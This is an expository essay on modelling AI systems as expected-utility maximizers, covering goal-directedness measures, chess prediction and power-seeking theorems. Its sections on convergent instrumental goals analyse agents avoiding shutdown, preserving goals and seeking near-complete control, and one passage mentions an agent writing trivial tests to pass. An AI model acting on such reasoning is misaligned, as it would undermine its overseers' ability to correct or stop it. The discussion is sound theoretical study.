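The researcher John Wentworth called it "wildly misleading" to claim that all behaviour can be rationalized as expected-utility maximization. In Wentworth's view, coherence theorems start from some notion of resources and outcomes, and are empty only when that notion is trivial. Wentworth's example is the bacterium E. coli, which has to use limited resources efficiently as it swims in search of food. If we take energy as the resource and food as the outcome, a bacterium that kept taking a long loop to food it could have reached directly would count against the model. Wentworth expects the theorems to make substantial predictions about E. coli, and accepts that these might be wrong.

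Wentworth also argued that the trick with histories works less well when we know what a system would do in circumstances that didn't arise. Whether that is true depends on which circumstances we vary. Shah's construction already covers the agent's action after every possible history, so knowing its reactions to more inputs doesn't weaken the construction. But if we can offer the agent the same three complete histories in different pairs, for instance by telling it which button leads to which, it could choose in a cycle, and no utility function over histories would fit. The fruit count applies again, as long as the description of each outcome leaves out which other option was on offer.

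Shah agreed that the model has content when we know this sort of counterfactual behaviour, and that the necessary assumptions about a particular system, such as what counts as a limited resource, are often easy and obvious. Shah still rejected arguments that infer a system is dangerous from its intelligence alone. The remaining disagreement therefore matters little to someone modelling a specific system.

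### Preferring simple utility functions

Another way to exclude Shah's construction is to penalize complexity. A forum post, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as an expected-utility maximizer. A program can predict the twitching robot just by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that used Shah's utility function would also have to model the world and compare the results of different twitches, and its predictions would be no better. The post also considers how much effort prediction takes. This favours treating a chess program as trying to win, as in Dennett's example, over working through its source code by hand.

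A program's length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes the comparison by at most a fixed amount. Physical limits also exclude some policies. If an agent makes one of two observations at each step, about 10⁹⁰ histories are possible after 300 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no machine could store a separate, arbitrary action for each. Shah replied to this line of argument that a robot twitching at random is easy to build and still has no goal.

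Shah also objected that the proposal proves too much, because for many people without technical expertise, the best available model of a laptop is that it pursues some goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This is a good objection to inferring danger from the definition, but not to using the definition for prediction. If treating the laptop as goal-directed gives those people their best predictions, they should do it. Another commenter pointed out that to learn whether the shortest predictor is an expected-utility maximizer, we have to work out how the system behaves, and by then we could answer our questions about its behaviour directly. That is less of a problem when we have a record of past behaviour and want to predict what the system will do in a new situation.

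### Testing whether a goal-based description helps

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, give a formula for comparing two descriptions of a system. An "agent" description predicts its actions from a goal. A "device" description predicts them from a direct rule linking inputs to outputs. If the two start out equally likely, Bayes's rule gives:

P(agent given the actions) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

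M_agent is the average probability, over all goals on a list, that the agent descriptions assigned to the observed actions. M_device is the same average for the device descriptions.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In each agent description, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. In each device description, its next move depends on what is directly in front of it and the direction it last moved. The odds below are calculated from the probabilities they report.

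| Path | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | Device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a simple rule would be unlikely to lead there. Both descriptions fit the random path badly, and it counts as a device only because the device description fits slightly better. So a system can count as a device even when we have no good way to predict it.

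The result also depends on which goals are on the list. In another test, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned to the green one. The device description was far better when each agent description had a single fixed goal, but the agent description was better by an even larger margin when Orseau and colleagues let the goal change along the way.

With only four goals on the list, none of them can be "do exactly what the triangle did". By a theorem of McGregor and colleagues, a list of every possible goal would include at least one that fits whatever deterministic path the triangle took. The test would then depend entirely on how much weight each goal got. Orseau and colleagues suggest halving the weight for each extra bit needed to describe the goal or device. They note that this makes the two hard to tell apart, because a device's program can contain a complete planner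 for a fixed number of extra bits. They therefore also consider penalizing programs that take a long time to run.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a utility function predicts a system's decisions than random guessing does. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

MEG = maximum over β of the average of [ sum over decisions of ( log P_β(action taken) − log(1 / number of options) ) ]

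P_β is the softmax rule from the previous section with the utilities multiplied by β, so a large positive β describes a chooser that almost always picks the option with the highest utility. The average is over the system's actual behaviour.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best value of β makes softmax predict that rate exactly. The average log probability of its moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing at random, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the same utility function with a negative β predicts its behaviour just as well.

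For a sequence of decisions, they calculate MEG as follows:

1. Start with a guess for β.
2. Use a softened version of the Bellman equation to find the policy that this β predicts.
3. Compare the average utility that the real system gets with the average for the predicted policy.
4. Raise β if the real system gets more, and lower it if the real system gets less.
5. Repeat until the two match, then calculate the score.

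If the utility function is unknown, the method adjusts it and β together. This search can miss the best utility function, so the result is only a lower bound.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how well a utility function predicts an agent's behaviour. In one test, an agent walks past a cliff to reach a goal on a grid while wind pushes it towards the edge. When the goal was enlarged from one square to four, an optimal agent's MEG for the official utility function fell, because more policies reach a large goal and reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. MEG stayed high when it was calculated by searching for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the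 official one.

If the utility function can rank the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for goal-directedness, as in Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by ranking only other things, such as positions on the grid. They note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs wouldn't be very informative. But a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal, because the modeller may have left out something that the system does pursue.

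### Tests on language models

A low MEG score can also mean that a system is trying but lacks the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its capabilities:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full capability − random performance)

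In one task, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with a tool that gives noisy readings. Suppose random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill would allow 18 cm, and it actually builds towers of 17.1 cm. The model has achieved 2.1 cm of a possible 3 cm improvement over random choice, so its goal-directedness score is 0.7. In the real experiments, most models scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still useful because the instructions specify the desired outcome before the model acts.

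Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested which features of a task affect a model's choices. They had gpt-oss-20b, the small open model Okcu and colleagues used, find its way to a goal square on a grid. Reflecting the grid, rotating it or swapping the start and the goal did not significantly change how well the model did. That supports leaving a grid's orientation out of the description of an outcome.

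A useless key changed the model's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked it up 67% of the time. A utility function that ranks outcomes only by whether the model reaches the goal doesn't predict this attraction. We could account for it by adding "has the key" to the outcomes, but the model might instead believe that the key is useful, or keys might distract it. To tell these explanations apart, we would need new grids, such as ones in which the key lies at various distances from the shortest path.

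Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system counts as an agent depends on choices the observer makes, including where to draw the boundary around the system and which goals count as meaningful. For instance, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could count as having the goal of doing so. Abel and colleagues leave open how to make these choices, but suggest predictive power as one possible criterion. That criterion is enough for a modeller who only wants predictions, provided the modeller makes the choices before seeing the behaviour used to test them.

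### Rules for fixing the outcomes in advance

Before looking at the data, the modeller should:

1. **List the features that make two outcomes different.** For a delivery robot, these might be whether the mail arrived, how long it took and whether the robot was damaged. Everything else, such as the exact position of its wheels, doesn't count.
2. **Leave out the agent's own actions unless there is a specific reason to include one.** An assistant may avoid lying whatever the consequences, so "told a lie" can be a feature. "Did what it did" can't.
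3. **Add only the history that the goal needs.** For the author who wants at least one reader every year, it is enough to record whether any year so far has passed without one.
4. **Name the resources.** If the agent is supposed to care about energy or money only for what it can do with them, say so. Wasting them then counts against the model.
5. **Limit ties.** Decide which outcomes the agent may be indifferent between, and what the model predicts when it is.
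6. **Fix the beliefs separately.** Use what the agent has observed or been told, and don't invent a belief to explain an awkward choice.
7. **Count what the model forbids.** If every possible pattern of choices would fit, collecting data is pointless until the outcomes are coarser.
8. **Collect new choices after any change.** If a useless key turns out to matter, add it to the list, but test the new model on grids that played no part in the decision to add it.

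## Predicting results without predicting actions

Even a modeller who knows a very capable agent's utility function often can't predict the agent's next action, because doing so may take as much skill as the agent has. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that we can still often predict the outcome.

Suppose Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player watching the game can guess a move only by looking for the best one they can see, so in any given position they would guess the same move whichever of the two was playing. They still expect Kasparov to win, because they believe he is the stronger player. A vast number of final positions fit that prediction, but a draw or a loss would refute it.

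Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict a single turn but can confidently predict that they will reach the airport, and would predict the same if the friend lived across town and took a completely different route. We usually predict things by working forwards from the present, but the visitor can make this prediction without knowing where the drive starts.

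Such a prediction needs two things:

1. **A known goal.** The friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, and Kasparov wants to win. If Kasparov were trying to let a child win an exhibition game, the usual prediction would fail, although Kasparov's skill would be the same.
2. **Enough ability to reach it.** The friend has to plan well and know the roads. How much ability is enough depends on the obstacles. Kasparov presumably wanted to win in 1997 too, but lost 3.5–2.5 to the computer Deep Blue, as the computer scientist Kenneth Regan recounts in *Chess and Informatics* (2017).

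One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, yet nobody considers gravity intelligent. But the ball gets stuck if someone blocks the hole, whereas a driver who meets a closed road finds another. Another commenter noted that a thermostat set to 20°C fits Yudkowsky's description well. We can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. This is a fair point, and it means that predictable results aren't evidence of much intelligence. The driver differs from the thermostat in the range of obstacles it can overcome.

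A correct prediction of the result can also leave out what we most want to know. The visitor can't tell whether the friend will speed. In the earlier coding example, an observer who knew that the agent wanted its code to pass the tests and could make that happen would have been able to predict a pass, but not whether the agent would solve the problem or write tests that any trivial program would pass.

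### Results and moves in chess

Chess is a good place to test Yudkowsky's claim because the goal is known, ratings measure ability, and websites record hundreds of millions of games. The Elo system turns the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A 400-point advantage gives an expected score of 10/11, or about 0.91. A draw counts as half a win, so the expected score can be higher than the chance of winning. For example, a player who wins 85% of games and draws 12% also scores 0.91.

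Predictions of results become more reliable over a longer contest. *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* (Regan, 2012) considers a player rated 2400 who faces one rated 2600. The weaker player might win 10% of games and draw 30%, for an expected score of 25%. If the games are independent, that player has less than a 1% chance of winning a 12-game match. Predictions of moves become less reliable over a longer sequence. The best published model of human play predicts about 57% of moves correctly. If its successes were independent, it would predict ten moves in a row about once in 270 attempts.

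However, the Elo formula doesn't contain a utility function. It extrapolates from past results, and it would work equally well for a forecaster who didn't know the rules of chess. Its accuracy therefore supports the claim that proven ability predicts results, but it isn't much evidence for expected-utility theory. Knowing an agent's goal matters more when it faces a situation its past record doesn't cover, such as a closed road.

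Past results can also mislead when conditions change. Regan estimates ratings from the quality of players' moves. At the 2012 World Blitz championship, where players started with three minutes each, a field with an average rating of 2715 played at a level of about 2135, a drop of about 580 points. In rapid events with 25 minutes each, the drop was only about 210 points. A modeller who measured these players' ability in slow games would have badly overestimated their play in fast ones.

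### Why engines predict human moves badly

If knowing a player's goal were enough to predict their moves, a program that excels at winning would be good at predicting people who are trying to win. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested this on chess games from Lichess. They made nine test sets of roughly 500,000 positions each, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900. They left out opening moves, which players often memorize, and moves made with under 30 seconds left.

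They tested two engines. Stockfish searches through possible continuations and scores the resulting positions. Leela Chess Zero combines search with a neural network that learned by playing against itself. They then trained a third system, Maia, on human games to predict the next human move, using a network like Leela's. The table also includes later systems.

| System | What it aims to do | Human moves matched | Test |
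|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Win | 33–41% | Lichess, 2020 study |
| Leela | Win | At most 46% | Lichess, 2020 study |
| Maia | Predict human moves | 46–53% | Lichess, 2020 study |
| Maia | Predict human moves | 51.6% | Blitz games |
| Maia-2 | Predict human moves | 52.0% | Blitz games |
| GPT-3.5 | Predict text | 53.7% | Blitz games |
| Allie | Predict human moves | 55.9% | Blitz games |
| Maia-3 | Predict human moves | 57.1% | Blitz games |
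| Otter | Predict human moves | 55.2% | Rapid games |

The blitz results come from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which compared the systems on the same 884,049 positions. The figure for Otter comes from *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) and isn't directly comparable because people had more time to think in those games.

Weakening an engine doesn't make it play like a weaker human. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited Stockfish to searching between 1 and 15 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. Every version matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves, and the deepest search generally predicted even weak players' moves best. Each Maia model, by contrast, was best at predicting the moves of players rated close to those it had learned from.

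The engines and the people presumably share the goal of winning, so different goals can't explain most of the gap. People can't search as far as an engine, and they overlook things that it finds. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added even a small search to Maia, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, because it began to reject natural-looking moves for reasons the human player hadn't noticed. Maia also predicted blunders better than the engines, which look only for good moves and so have no basis for predicting mistakes.

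Human choices also depend on things that don't affect which move is best. Kumar S found that giving a model the last 20 moves raised its accuracy by 5.2 points, and adding information about the clock raised it by another 2.4. Since the board already contains nearly everything needed to find the best move, the earlier moves help by providing information about the player, such as a plan or a habit.

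The other difficulty is that many positions have several good moves. The strongest versions of Stockfish and Leela in the 2020 study chose the same move only 47% of the time, although both were extremely strong and had the same objective, to win. Even a modeller who knows an agent's goal and can consult an equally strong agent may therefore predict fewer than half of the first agent's moves.

Chess moves are much easier to predict when the alternatives are clearly worse. During the 2006 world championship match between Vladimir Kramnik and Veselin Topalov, Topalov's manager accused Kramnik of using a computer. Regan found that Kramnik had matched an engine on 29 of the last 32 moves of one game. But 21 of those moves were forced, and on another five, several moves were equally good. On the remaining six, Kramnik matched the engine four times and made clear mistakes twice, a result Regan judged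 indistinguishable from chance.

Regan's statistical model builds on this principle. An engine scores every legal move, and the model converts the scores into probabilities that a player with a given rating will choose each move. In its simplest form:

P(move) / P(best move) = exp(−(δ/s)^c)

Here δ is how much worse the move is than the best one, s measures the player's sensitivity to small differences (smaller means more sensitive), and c measures how consistently the player avoids blunders. When c is 1, this is the softmax rule with temperature s. If s is half a pawn, a move that loses two pawns is about 2% as likely as the best move when c is 1, and about one nine-millionth as likely when c is 2. The version Regan used in practice is more complicated, but it also combines an engine's evaluations with human fallibility.

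Regan's model is better suited to predicting totals than single moves. For 71 moves from the 2010 Chess Olympiad, it predicted that a grandmaster would match an engine 60.1% of the time, plus or minus 10.7 percentage points. The actual figure was 71.8%, and an accomplice later confessed to passing on computer moves in those games. The 60.1% was a forecast for a very strong player in slow games, so it doesn't mean that the model predicts human moves better than Maia does.

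The chess evidence suggests that modellers of AI systems should predict a system's next action from records of its behaviour, and the result from its goal and ability. It also suggests that they should not assume a system with a known goal will take the action they would take in its place.

### Subgoals that many goals share

The Kasparov prediction depends on knowing the goal. Other predictions are supposed to work even when we know very little about the goal, because many goals call for the same means. Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that agents with almost any goal will have reason to stay in operation, keep their goals unchanged, improve themselves and acquire resources. In the standard example, a robot sent to fetch coffee has reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's off. Researchers call such means convergent instrumental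 goals, and many group them as forms of power.

For example, suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door lets it pick any of three end states, and the right door leads to a single end state. We know nothing about the agent's utilities for these states except that each was drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four states is then equally likely to be the best, and three of them are behind the left door, so the agent goes left with probability 3/4.

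This assumes that the agent cares only about the end state, that using a door carries no penalty, and that the agent knows what is behind each door and reliably gets what it picks. If the right door leads to shutdown and the left door to 1,000 other end states, the agent has only a 1 in 1,001 chance of choosing shutdown.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a more general result that doesn't need random utilities. Suppose the four states have utilities 10, 6, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to shuffle those numbers among the states, and in 18 of them the 10 is behind the left door. For any four different numbers, the highest is behind the left door in three-quarters of the shuffles.

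Their main theorem concerns an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. Each option leads to a set of long-run patterns the agent could settle into, such as staying in one state forever. Suppose one set contains a copy of the other, just as the three states on the left contain a copy of the one on the right. Then, under some conditions on how the sets overlap with everything else the agent can reach, at least as many shuffles of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Since shutdown is a single state the agent can't leave, agents of this kind tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

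Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as follows:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over reward functions of [V(s) − r(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can get from state s onwards, and r(s) is the reward for being in s now. The first factor stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can either stay put or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3.

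The result depends on how much the agent cares about the future. With γ = 0, it considers only the reward in the next state, so if each door opens onto a corridor with its own random reward, the agent is equally likely to choose either. The result also depends on how finely the modeller divides the outcomes. Splitting the single state behind the right door into five lowers the probability that the agent goes left from 3/4 to 3/8.

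Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only optimal policies in environments with finitely many states that the agent can observe fully. They also note that designers try to choose good rewards, so not every shuffle is equally likely, which limits what we can predict about any particular system. A designer who gives shutdown the highest utility gets an agent that shuts down, even if agents would avoid shutdown under most shuffles. In the off-switch game, the robot often let a human stop it because it could learn about its own utility from the human's decision, whereas Turner and colleagues' agents already know their rewards.

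Most utility functions can also favour an option with less power, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves with a counterexample. In a different counterexample, an agent can go to a room with two end states, or be sent at random to one of 1,000 other rooms, of which 800 have two end states and 200 have three. If utilities are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the best state in the first room averages 0.667 and the gamble averages 0.683, so the gamble has more power. But because the gamble averages over so many rooms, it is worth very nearly 0.683 for almost any utility function. The best state in the first room is worth more than that about 53% of the time, so most utility functions favour the first room.

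### Gallow's objection

Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but most don't try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Likewise, an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop new technology first. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws a similar distinction and argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't support predictions of catastrophic power-seeking.

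Gallow then calculates what an agent with random desires would do. Its desires assign a number to each complete way the world could be, including what the agent does, and each number is independent of the others. In any single decision, such an agent is as likely to prefer option A to option B as the reverse. That holds even if A is "acquire resources" and B is "do nothing", because the agent might dislike acquiring resources. With three options, the agent has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one.

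Gallow does find three biases:

- **Leaving less to chance.** A risky option's expected utility is an average over several random numbers, so it tends to be less extreme than that of a sure thing and is less often the highest of three or more. In one illustration, the option that leaves least to chance has a 38% chance of being chosen, against 33% and 29% for the others.
- **Keeping its desires.** If the agent keeps its desires, it can later choose between two prizes. If it changes them, it will certainly take the first. Two of the three possible results follow from keeping them, so by the same count as before, it keeps them with probability 2/3.
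- **Having more choices later.** Suppose that the agent is offered a different prize each day for ten days and can take only one. Nine of the ten prizes require it to wait on the first day, so the chance that it waits is 9/10.

The last of these is the two-door case again, so Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues about the mathematics, but they differ on what it implies about survival. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support predictions of catastrophe.

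Philosophers also dispute the bias towards keeping desires. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality (taking effective means to one's ends) doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow's calculations are a good answer to the claim that rationality alone makes an agent seek resources, but they rely on the strong assumption that all the utilities are independent. An agent that wants paperclips gives similar utilities to worlds with similar numbers of paperclips, and steel is useful to it in nearly all of them. Many goals that people give AI systems have this structure. A count over all possible desires can't tell us whether a particular system will seek resources, because that depends on the system's goals, how resources would help achieve them, and what the system would have to give up to get those resources.

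### When power is predictive

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim. Earlier theorems assumed that the agent maximizes a discounted sum of rewards or that its environment has a particular structure. Tarsney instead allows any utility function over a finite set of final outcomes and any finite sequence of choices and chance events. The agent still has to maximize expected utility, which Tarsney calls a substantive assumption.

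Tarsney finds that power is a convergent goal in this setting, but also proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options. Suppose one option gives an agent control of a factory, another gives it control of a laboratory, and neither lets it do everything the other does. Which option gives it more useful power may then depend on its goal. If so, we can't predict its choice from the claim that agents seek power without knowing more about that goal.

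The prediction is stronger when an agent could gain nearly complete control. If its worst outcome has utility 0 and its best has utility 1, a 95% chance of being able to bring about any outcome it likes is worth at least 0.95, whatever it wants. The agent would prefer another option only if that option were worth more than 0.95, and for most utility functions, few ordinary options are that good.

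This makes the theory hard to check where it matters most. Today's systems mostly choose between limited options, which may not have a clear ranking by power, and nobody can safely run an experiment that offers an AI near-absolute control. Tarsney defends only this step in the argument for catastrophic risk, and is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

### What has utility theory predicted?

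In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated whether expected-utility theory had a record that justified relying on it for advanced AI. Ngo asked whether its successes in economics were important evidence, or whether it had made other successful predictions. Yudkowsky answered that the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, since evolution had shaped humans to survive on the savanna, yet they had also gone to the Moon.

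Ngo replied that this was evidence for utility as an abstraction, and asked again for successful predictions. Yudkowsky said that these were rare because people had already made shallow versions of the theory's deep predictions. For example, evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex, which a sceptic can dismiss as common sense even though it follows from the theory. He said utility theory predicts that people want some things more than others, think some possibilities more likely than others, and tend to do what will probably get them what they want most. If a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, the theory predicts that they will look for another. As with the airport, we can't predict from the theory which loophole they will find.

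Ngo accepted that fitting known facts counts in a theory's favour. But people often overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they have already seen, and Ngo thought advance predictions were almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky said that detailed predictions confirmed by experiment would be wonderful to have, but that people have to reason without them about most things, including AI, where the only two major examples of general optimization are natural selection and humans. Yudkowsky also predicted that an AI system trained until it solves many new kinds of problem will tend to judge outcomes by combining their value with their likelihood, but Ngo had asked for predictions that had already come true.

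Ngo had the stronger argument. Yudkowsky's examples are true, but most rival theories of human behaviour also imply that people want things and look for ways to get them. The examples therefore don't test the distinctive claim of expected utility theory, that one set of numbers, weighted by probabilities, accounts for many different choices.

Wentworth, who gave the earlier bacterium example, responded with predictions that do test this, though he said they hadn't been checked against any data. Suppose a cell can turn substance A into B without using energy, but needs energy to turn B back into A. Both reactions are useful, because sometimes A is scarce and sometimes B is. But running both at once wastes energy, so the cell should suppress one of them.

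Utility theory extends this to any number of reactions. At any moment, it should be possible to give each substance a value such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. No set of values fits a cell that runs both reactions in the example, because turning A into B would require B to be worth at least as much as A, and turning it back would require A to be worth at least as much as B plus the energy. Wentworth similarly predicted that the value of a stored resource such as fat should be a weighted sum of its values in the environments the organism might face next, with the same weights for every resource.

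Wentworth added that if a cell broke the pattern, biologists would probably find that it was spending the resources on something useful they hadn't yet understood. A commenter objected that this seemed to make the theory impossible to refute. Wentworth answered that this was itself a prediction, and that if biologists investigated and found nothing new, it would be very strong evidence against the theory. Another commenter compared this to an engine that seems to break the laws of thermodynamics, where the sensible response is to look for a hidden source of energy. Ngo was still unconvinced, and argued that theories of this kind are usually flexible enough to "predict" most outcomes unless someone specifies their predictions in advance.

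Wentworth's answer makes the prediction refutable in principle, but a determined biologist could probably find some benefit in almost any wasteful reaction. Wentworth had already mentioned that cells sometimes burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly. In a fair test, researchers would list the acceptable explanations, and how each would show up in an experiment, before measuring the reactions. They would then count how many of the reactions not covered by those explanations fit a single set of values, and compare that with how many would fit if the cell controlled each reaction independently.

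## What the representation theorems prove

Expected-utility theory's distinctive claim is that one set of numbers accounts for many different choices. This holds for only some agents, and representation theorems identify which ones. Each theorem lists axioms about preferences and proves that if an agent's preferences obey them, some utility function describes all its choices. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known one in the 1940s.

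### The four axioms

Suppose a delivery robot has preferences over three outcomes: a parcel arrives on time, arrives late or gets lost. Each of its options is a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome.

Completeness requires the agent, for every pair of lotteries, either to strictly prefer one to the other or to be indifferent between them. So the robot must be able to compare, for example, a guaranteed late delivery with a coin toss between on-time delivery and loss.

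This rules out preferential gaps. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) gives the example of someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference, they have a preferential gap. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with the dollar, even though they prefer the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

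Some economists equate preference with choice. Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory*, point out that completeness then holds automatically, since an agent always chooses something. EJT objects that an arbitrary choice doesn't show indifference. A modeller can look for a gap in the agent's preferences by making one option slightly better and checking whether the agent's choices change.

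Transitivity rules out cycles. If the robot ranks "on time" above "late" and "late" above "lost", it must rank "on time" above "lost". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case, Quinn's self-torturer. A man wears a device that gives electric shocks, with settings from 0 to 1,000, and earns $10,000 each time he turns it up by one. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the higher one for the money. But setting 1,000 is agony, and he would rather be at 0 with no money. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function fits them, yet many people find them reasonable.

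Continuity requires that if an agent prefers lottery A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. The robot must therefore accept a small enough risk of losing the parcel in return for a chance of delivering it on time instead of late. Steele and Stefánsson note that the many people who think they would never risk death for $10 would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

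An absolute ban on killing innocent people would break this axiom. As Steele and Stefánsson note, very many actions carry some tiny chance of killing someone. A robot with such a ban would always choose the route with the lowest chance of killing someone, and would consider punctuality only when routes tied on that chance.

Independence requires that an agent's preference between two lotteries not depend on the part they share. Because the robot prefers late delivery to loss, it must also prefer a 10% chance of late delivery to a 10% chance of loss if the parcel arrives on time in the other 90% of cases. The same must hold whatever happens in those other cases, as long as it is the same for both lotteries.

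The theorem also treats a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries as a single lottery with the same overall probabilities. It doesn't apply to an agent that reacts differently to a 50% chance of a 50% chance of a prize than to a 25% chance of the same prize.

### The theorem and its proof

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences obey the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u for which the following is true of every pair of lotteries L and M:

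the agent weakly prefers L to M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M)

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, gives a proof for finitely many outcomes that the proof checker Lean 4 has verified.

The preferences determine u except for its zero point and unit. Any other utility function that fits them has the form a × u + b, where a is positive, much as Fahrenheit relates to Celsius. So a utility of 0.9 isn't an absolute amount of desire. Steele and Stefánsson observe that two people can share every preference even if one finds the options either wonderful or terrible and the other finds them all rather poor.

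The proof shows how to build the utility function:

1. Rank the outcomes, which completeness and transitivity make possible. Give the best a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0.
2. For each other outcome x, find the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting x for certain and a gamble with a chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. The axioms guarantee that there is exactly one such p. Set u(x) = p.
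3. Take any lottery and replace each outcome in it with the matching gamble. By independence, the agent is indifferent to each replacement.
4. Add up the chances of the best outcome. The total is the sum of P(x) × u(x), which is the lottery's expected utility.
5. Compare lotteries by this total. The agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome to a lower one, so it prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

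On this scale, a lottery's expected utility is therefore the probability of the best outcome in a simple gamble that the agent considers just as good.

Suppose the robot is indifferent between a certain late delivery and a gamble with a 70% chance of on-time delivery and a 30% chance of loss. Late delivery then has a utility of 0.7. We can now predict its choice between two lotteries that nobody has ever offered it:

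| | On time | Late | Lost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Lottery B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.66 |

To the robot, B's 80% chance of late delivery is as good as a 56% chance of on-time delivery and a 24% chance of loss. That makes B as good as a 66% chance of on-time delivery, while A is as good as a 61% chance. The model therefore predicts that the robot will choose B. It would predict the same for any utility of late delivery above 0.6, so a rough measurement is enough here. If the robot chooses A, either the measurement was badly wrong or the robot's preferences violate an axiom.

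With three outcomes, that one measurement determines the choice between any two of the infinitely many lotteries. With n outcomes, n − 2 measurements are enough once we know which outcomes are best and worst.

Measuring each utility takes several choices. We can offer the robot a choice between late delivery and a 50% gamble, then replace the gamble with a 75% or 25% one depending on its answer, and continue halving the range each time. Seven choices narrow the indifference point to within one percentage point. If the robot obeys the axioms, we can therefore use 56 choices to measure all eight utilities to that precision and predict an unlimited number of other choices, except where two lotteries are nearly tied.

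The theorem gives no reason to think that any particular agent obeys its axioms. It also takes the probabilities as given, like the known odds in roulette.

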